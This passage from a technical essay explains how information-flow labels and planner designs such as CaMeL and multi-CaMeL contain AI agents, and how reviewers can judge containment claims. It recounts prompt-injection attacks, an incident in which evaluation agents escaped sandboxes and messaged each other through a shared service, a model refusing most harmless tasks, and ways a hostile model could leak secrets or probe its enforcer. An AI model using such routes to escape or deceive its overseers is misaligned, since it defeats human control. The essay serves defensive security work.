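ELBA uses an existing library, LIO, for information-flow control. LIO keeps a current label that rises as a program reads data. A program can run a sub-agent in a block with a separate label and receive the result sealed. Suppose Julie replies to the notes with a question. A sub-agent can read her message, find that it needs a date from an earlier meeting, look up the date and write an answer, which the main agent sends without reading. CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools, so it could not have looked up the date. If Julie's message contains an injection telling the sub-agent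 to remove a colleague from the company's chat system, LIO blocks that call because of the sub-agent's label, much as Flume restricts a process that has read Bob's page.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. The task set is small, but ELBA's lead with policies on also held for every model in much larger sets of runs that included attacks. Some of that lead may come from differences between the two systems' policies. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again after reading data.

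No attack in the ordinary benchmark succeeded against either system, even without policies, so those runs could not show whether the label checks worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed ELBA so that any sub-agent that received an injection got the attacker's text as its only prompt. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 runs per model. This count excludes 29 apparent successes that the researchers reviewed and found the benchmark had scored wrongly. In these runs, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without.

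CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, deals with another weakness of fixed plans. CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It turns the program into a state machine, marks every variable that might hold untrusted data, and passes the result to a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path. A rule for email might be

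AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The program for Julie breaks this rule at its third line. CaMeLoT then describes the faulty path to the planner, which can write a new program that takes the address from Bob's contacts.

These rules can also restrict the order of events, as in "never disconnect a computer from the network before a person approves it". CaMeL checks each call separately, so its policies do not naturally express such rules. Nikolaou and colleagues expressed 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies in this form. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, and CaMeL still has to check those, along with who may read each value. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, 22 plans failed under both systems for reasons unrelated to security. The two systems agreed on whether to allow 59 of the other 75 plans.

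Checking early also avoids a leak. When CaMeL refuses a call at run time, the refusal may depend on a secret, as Garby and colleagues found with CaMeL's retry loop. CaMeLoT's decision depends only on a program that the planner wrote before any data was read, so it reveals nothing about that data. CaMeLoT can repair a bad plan, but it does not help with the failed payment, because it has no new facts to plan with at that stage.

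### When protected agents do not form a protected system

Developers often divide a large task among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request and calls the other agents as tools. Each one treats the orchestrator's message as a request from its own user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack.

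1. The database agent fetched the records without showing them to its planner.
2. The orchestrator had its quarantined model summarise the records. It then inserted the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
3. The notification agent's planner read the whole message as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

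The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack, and the third followed a message as if it came from its user. The fault occurred in the last handover, where untrusted text lost its label and became a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it amounts to an endorsement that nobody decided to make. On Flume, a planner running with the integrity tag v could not have received the message, because the summary came from a source without v.

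Willison had warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, for useful systems of this kind, the problem is general. They say that an agent or system has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may choose among them. Their theorem applies to a system with at least two agents, arranged as a tree, under three conditions:

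- At least one tool returns untrusted data.
- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call the first and use the result in its input to the second. The two may be the same tool, and a sub-agent counts as a tool.

Such a system does not have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a sub-agent, a request can make it put the tool's result into the sub-agent's instructions. If it has a parent instead, a request can make the parent get the result from it and include that result in a second set of instructions to the same agent. In both cases, a planner reads untrusted data as if its user had written it.

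The theorem shows only that at least one request is unsafe. It depends mainly on the third condition, which holds for any system that lets agents write free text to one another. A designer can make the theorem inapplicable by restricting what that text may contain.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, does this by giving each call to a sub-agent two separate channels. In simplified form, the orchestrator now writes:

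```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads only `message`. The agent's program fetches the summary by name while it runs, so the planner never receives the summary's contents. The interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's result, and it keeps the labels on everything in `variables`. As a result, every planner in the system works only from trusted text, and the agents' programs together form one plan that follows from the user's request. The current version inherits CaMeL's failure to track dependencies created by skipped assignments, so the interpreter could still accept some messages that depend on untrusted data.

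### What the repair prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the repair on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo. It has the same 97 tasks and 35 attack goals but divides the tools in each of the four settings among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models under each design.

Attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but zero for GPT-5.5. The 0.2% represents about nine runs, all with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all involved boundary laundering. The attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who targeted the boundary would probably succeed more often.

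The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed when there were no attacks. AssetOpsBench is a set of tasks in maintaining industrial equipment. The researchers excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, leaving 112.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
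| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss from the repair modest, a description that fits AssetOpsBench better than MultiAgentDojo. The additional loss averages 3.2 percentage points on AssetOpsBench and almost 9 on MultiAgentDojo, where it exceeds 13 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Margins of error reach about 10 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

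Stronger models lose less performance with protection. Fable 5 scored low on MultiAgentDojo mostly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because the benchmark resembles an attack. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of protection.

Most failures under both forms of CaMeL occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The parent's program did not detect the substitution and used those records, because its planner had not accounted for that case.

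The experiments ran without security policies, so they tested whether an attacker can change the plan. They did not test the checks that would stop an attacker from replacing Julie's address within it. Turning on policies would probably reduce the completion rates further, as it did for CaMeL on the banking and Slack tasks.

Multi-CaMeL also covers only systems where each agent has one parent and communicates with it through calls and replies. Agents that write to a shared memory or message one another directly have no single boundary where an interpreter could separate instructions from data. Every channel between them would need to carry labels, as files and pipes do in Flume.

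## Judging whether an AI agent is contained

Suppose Bob's employer wants to give an agent access to his mailbox and asks a reviewer whether the agent is contained. The vendor reports that no attack succeeded in its tests. That result means little until the reviewer knows what the design should prevent and what the vendor tried, so the tests come last in a sensible review:

1. Name the adversary.
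2. List every path by which data can leave or actions can take effect, including services that the agent shares with others.
3. Find out who wrote the labels and the policy, and who can change them.
4. Ask which property the design guarantees.
5. Check whether the tests exercise that property.

### Three adversaries

The threat may come from outside text, the model's mistakes, or the model pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, recommends assuming nothing about the model's behaviour. The rules should then hold whatever causes the model to attempt a forbidden action.

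Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which an agent could leak data by mistake, without an attacker. Alex asks his agent to answer his email, which includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the labels allow only Alex to read what it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco without approval.

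A policy that stops one adversary may not stop another. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel allows any message the agent generates in a trusted context. For other messages, it checks whether every channel member is allowed to read them, and asks the user if some are not. The first rule is a reasonable defense against prompt injection, because injected text could not have influenced the message. But an agent that had read only trusted documents could still mistakenly post a confidential one to members who aren't allowed to read it. A reviewer who worries about mistakes or a hostile model should delete that rule and accept that the user will be asked more often.

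*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such checks are necessary even for a well-trained model, though some developers disagree. It accepts that training and filters can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make an agent slower and less useful. But it argues that the controls are still needed because a user's instructions are often ambiguous, so a model can misjudge what they authorise, and because an attacker can look for an input that changes the model's decision. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness, and attackers have beaten both together.

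This reply is convincing for any limit that someone can write as a rule. It is weaker for an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data", because formal policy languages cannot express what counts as sensitive in each situation. For such instructions, the model's judgement may be the only defence.

### Eleven attacks and the routes they used

The paper examines eleven attacks on AI products, published in 2024 and 2025, and identifies the security principles each one violated. Its summary table lists secure information flow as violated in all eleven. The other principles in the table are least privilege (granting only the permissions a task needs), complete mediation (checking every request), protecting the trusted computing base from tampering, and allowing for human error.

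| Product or attack | Route | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | data hidden in a link that the user clicks | least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | a testing tool that puts the agent's files online | least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | the address of an invisible image | tampering |
| Amp | changes to the agent's own settings | tampering |
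| DeepSeek | a script that runs in the user's browser | complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | control codes that a terminal obeys | complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | private details pasted into a web page | human error |
| Devin, secrets | web requests and shell commands | least privilege |
| Cursor | instructions in a support ticket | least privilege |
| Claude Code | address lookups by an approved command | least privilege |
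| AI ClickFix | a command copied from a web page to a terminal | least privilege, human error |

The paper's longer descriptions differ on the other principles in three cases, but they also include information flow every time. Eleven out of eleven is still less significant than it seems, because the paper counts both leaked secrets and incoming instructions from strangers, so almost any successful prompt injection would qualify. Ten of the eleven also come from one security researcher's blog, so they do not show how common each kind of attack is.

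Knowing how data can leak is more useful to a reviewer than knowing the number of leaks. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact an outside machine, but its developers let `ping` run without approval. `ping` looks up the machine name it is given, so an injected instruction could leak a secret by putting it in the name. Labels would have stopped this only if somebody had listed `ping` as a way to reach the network. Checking at the network connection, as Flume does, is safer because it also covers commands that nobody thought to list.

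### A shared service that joined separate agents

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and no outside attacker was involved.

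Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes could all reach one internal service for installing software packages. Agents that should have worked alone used this service to leave messages for one another. They also made it send internet requests on their behalf, which made it a confused deputy.

Labels show what safe sharing would have required. Suppose each run has its own tag, t₁ or t₂, the package service has an empty label, and neither the runs nor the service has any privilege over the tags.

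| Flow | Secrecy condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Service to run 1 | {} ⊆ {t₁} | allowed |
| Run 1 to service | {t₁} ⊆ {} | blocked |
| Run 1 to run 2 | {t₁} ⊆ {t₂} | blocked |

Run 1 can read packages but cannot leave a message for run 2. However, the rule that prevents such messages also blocks ordinary package requests, because each request is itself a message to the service. The operator could give each run a complete read-only copy of the packages, or its own copy of the service with that run's tag, though this copy of the service could not contact the internet. Giving one shared service privilege over all the tags would be easier, but would make a large general-purpose program part of the TCB.

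Closing a known route did not stop the agents from communicating. OpenAI says its staff rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which erased the messages. The staff handling the outage had not understood how much the agents were communicating, and the agents soon found another way to leave messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already alerted the company on June 27.

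In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Matthew Green points out that email, Slack and shared documents could serve the same role for personal agents as the package service. A message that hijacks one agent could make that agent send the message on to the next, spreading like a computer worm. The reviewer's list of paths should therefore include Bob's mailbox and any document that other people's agents can read.

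### Who wrote the policy, and what it promises

In the Amp attack, the attacker used injected text to make the agent edit the file that listed which commands could run without approval. The attacker then controlled the list, regardless of who had originally written it. Similarly, in the ChatGPT attack, an outside page could write to the memory that the app later used as a record of the user's preferences. The reviewer should check that the agent cannot change its own policy, its labels or any stored text that counts as trusted.

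Some systems use a language model to turn a person's instructions into a formal policy. The translation is correct only if the policy and the instructions give the same decision in every state the system can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous and any automatic judge of their meaning is unreliable. Enforcing the policy exactly does not correct a mistake in it. When a vendor calls a defence deterministic, the reviewer should therefore ask where its rules come from.

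A claimed property is easier to judge when restated as a sentence about Bob. Control-flow integrity, the aim of multi-CaMeL, means that a stranger's email cannot add a new kind of step to the agent's plan, but the email may still change the recipient in an existing step unless a data policy is also switched on. Under explicit secrecy, which FIDES claims, the agent cannot copy Bob's diary into a public post, though its choice of post may reveal something about the diary. Only noninterference rules out both kinds of leak, and only through the channels in its model.

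### What a zero attack rate means

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an attack in which text in a public database tries to make an agent read a private one. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the attack failed in all five trials. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

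p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 5, this gives p ≈ 0.45, so five failed attempts are compatible with an attack that works up to 45% of the time.

| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 949 | 0.32% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Even a low attack success rate may be unacceptable. If 0.3% of malicious emails succeed, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

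The main reason to trust CaMeL in this experiment is that, by design, the planner never sees the text in the public database, so that text cannot make the planner add a call to the private one. The five trials are a useful check that the code runs as intended, but they would be very weak evidence for a defence that relied on the model to recognise attacks.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Multi-CaMeL's evaluation included 949 attacks on each model, but these reused 35 attack goals, so they provide less evidence than 949 independent attempts. The goals were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and target its weakest point.

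A test can also leave out part of the claim. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their agents with no security policies on the data, for the sensible reason that any policy would have been an arbitrary choice and the results would have depended on it. Their results are therefore evidence about whether an attacker can change the plan, but not about whether CaMeL's data policies would stop a stranger from replacing Julie's email address.

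A result of zero successful attacks is more informative if the tester also runs the same attacks without the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-CaMeL tests even without CaMeL, so its zero with CaMeL is almost no evidence that CaMeL works. The tester can also stop relying on the attack's wording to mislead the model. Zhou and colleagues did this for ELBA by giving sub-agents the attacker's text as their only prompt. Replacing the model with a program that requests every forbidden call goes further and tests the enforcer directly. The vendor should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

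### What developers have deployed

Microsoft has gone furthest in putting labels into developer tools. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental, opt-in feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. A stranger submits a report with instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents. The agent may read the file, but its context then becomes private. Because the posting tool accepts only public data, the framework blocks the post or asks the user.

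This protection depends on the developer labelling the tool that reads the file. If a tool has no label, the framework treats its output as trusted and public, so a forgotten label could let the secret through. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would protect against forgotten integrity labels but block more harmless work, and unlabelled output would still count as public unless that default changed too.

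Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental flow control to Copilot CLI, a coding agent, behind a feature flag. It checks only selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server can label some of the data, marking material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. These labels are easy to assign, but they don't track where text originally came from. If an employee copies a stranger's message into a private repository, the message is labeled trusted even though no one has vetted it.

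Google took a different approach in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of websites for each task: those the agent may read, and those where it may also click and type. If Bob's bank is in neither set, a hijacked agent cannot read his account there. But data from any readable site can go to any writable one, as in a divided program without labels. The first version tracked only the writable set.

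A separate model decides which sites are relevant. It does not see web content, so a page cannot influence it directly, but it still relies on judgement rather than a fixed rule. Chrome also allows the agent's model to generate only known, public URLs, which stops it from putting a secret inside a new URL. The choice among known URLs can still leak a small amount of information. If an attacker controls 1,024 known pages and can see which one the agent visits, each visit can leak log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

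Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome's paid business version applies its data-loss rules to agents and gives an agent no more access than its user has. The second measure is access control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take with it.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode cuts connections without tracking what passes through them. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The mode also switches off features such as the browsing agent. These restrictions apply even to conversations that contain no secrets.

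OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the channels that the mode leaves open. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and a business's administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid actions whose effects an attacker might see, which requires them to analyze information flows by hand.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), designers should give an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and communicating externally or changing anything. An agent may start with web access and later read private data if it first permanently gives up external communication. Flume's rule on open network connections works similarly.

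The rule is easy to apply, but it was written to address risks from outside text. It allows an agent that reads only trusted input to hold private data and send messages, so a mistake or a hostile model could still leak the data. Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes.

| Defence | What it limits | Does it track flows? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Agent Framework | tool calls, by context label | yes | experimental, opt-in |
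| Copilot CLI | selected GitHub tool calls | yes | experimental, behind a flag |
| Chrome's origin sets | sites the agent may read or use | no, only which sites it can connect | simpler first version in Chrome |
| Lockdown Mode | outbound connections | no | optional setting |
| Rule of Two | combinations of powers in a session | no, the designer reasons about them | guideline |

### When the model is the adversary

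The incident at OpenAI strengthened a second objection to outside controls, that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident violated known principles. The sandboxes blocked direct connections but did not mediate requests through the package service, the service's shared storage let information flow between runs, and agents turned access meant for packages into general internet access. People can also inspect explicit rules, check them against a specification and tighten them.

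This reply shows that the failure was avoidable in principle, but it does not settle the objection, because one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a violation of some principle. People must also be able to build a complete boundary around a capable agent in practice, and even according to the paper, this is difficult when the boundary includes large, general-purpose services. The evidence favours a small enforcer and few shared services.

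One advantage of labels is that they do not depend on the model's good behaviour. Krohn and Tromer's theorem covers any user program, however malicious. For an agent, the secrecy rule already assumes that the model's output may contain everything in its context, so a hostile model needs no stricter rule. A model trained on private files is an exception because its output may reveal them even when the context is empty. Its output should therefore carry the files' label from the start.

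The integrity rule does need to change. FIDES treats a call as trusted if the model has read only trusted text, which assumes that the model itself is sound. Without that assumption, every output is untrusted:

label(output) = label(context) ⊔ untrusted.

If the model is treated as an adversary, trusted code or a person must endorse every consequential call. This applies to CaMeL too, because a hostile planner could write a program that deletes Bob's files. The agent can then take no important action on its own, which is the largest loss of usefulness from treating the model this way.

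Even under these rules, a hostile model has three ways to get information out:

- **Wording:** It can encode a secret in the phrasing of a message that Bob approves.
- **Choice of action:** It can reveal a secret through which permitted calls it makes, in what order and when. Twenty choices among four harmless calls can carry 40 bits. Full noninterference would block this route, apart from timing.
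- **Probing:** It can request forbidden calls, learn from the refusals and look for bugs in the enforcer.

Probing is the most serious, because a bug in the enforcer can remove every other limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the enforcer to an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any call from a hostile process. OpenSSH's monitor shuts down at the first request not allowed at the current stage. An agent's enforcer probably can't be so strict, because an honest model will also run into blocks, but it can stop the agent after a few refusals and alert someone.

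If the enforcer works correctly, flow control can still limit how much information the agent leaks. Suppose the agent must send outsiders exactly 20 replies a day, each chosen from eight fixed replies, at set times and to recipients it cannot choose. Its replies can then carry at most 20 × log₂ 8 = 60 bits a day. Leaking a page of 32,000 bits would take at least 534 days, but the agent could finish leaking a 128-bit key on the third day. The key should therefore stay outside the agent's context, and the agent should call a tool that uses the key without revealing it.

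No such bound limits the harm a hostile model can do through actions it is allowed to take. If Bob lets it write code for his company, it can plant a flaw without moving any secret. An integrity label can keep that code out of use until someone has reviewed it, but the reviewer still has to find the flaw. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The company says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capability and access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.
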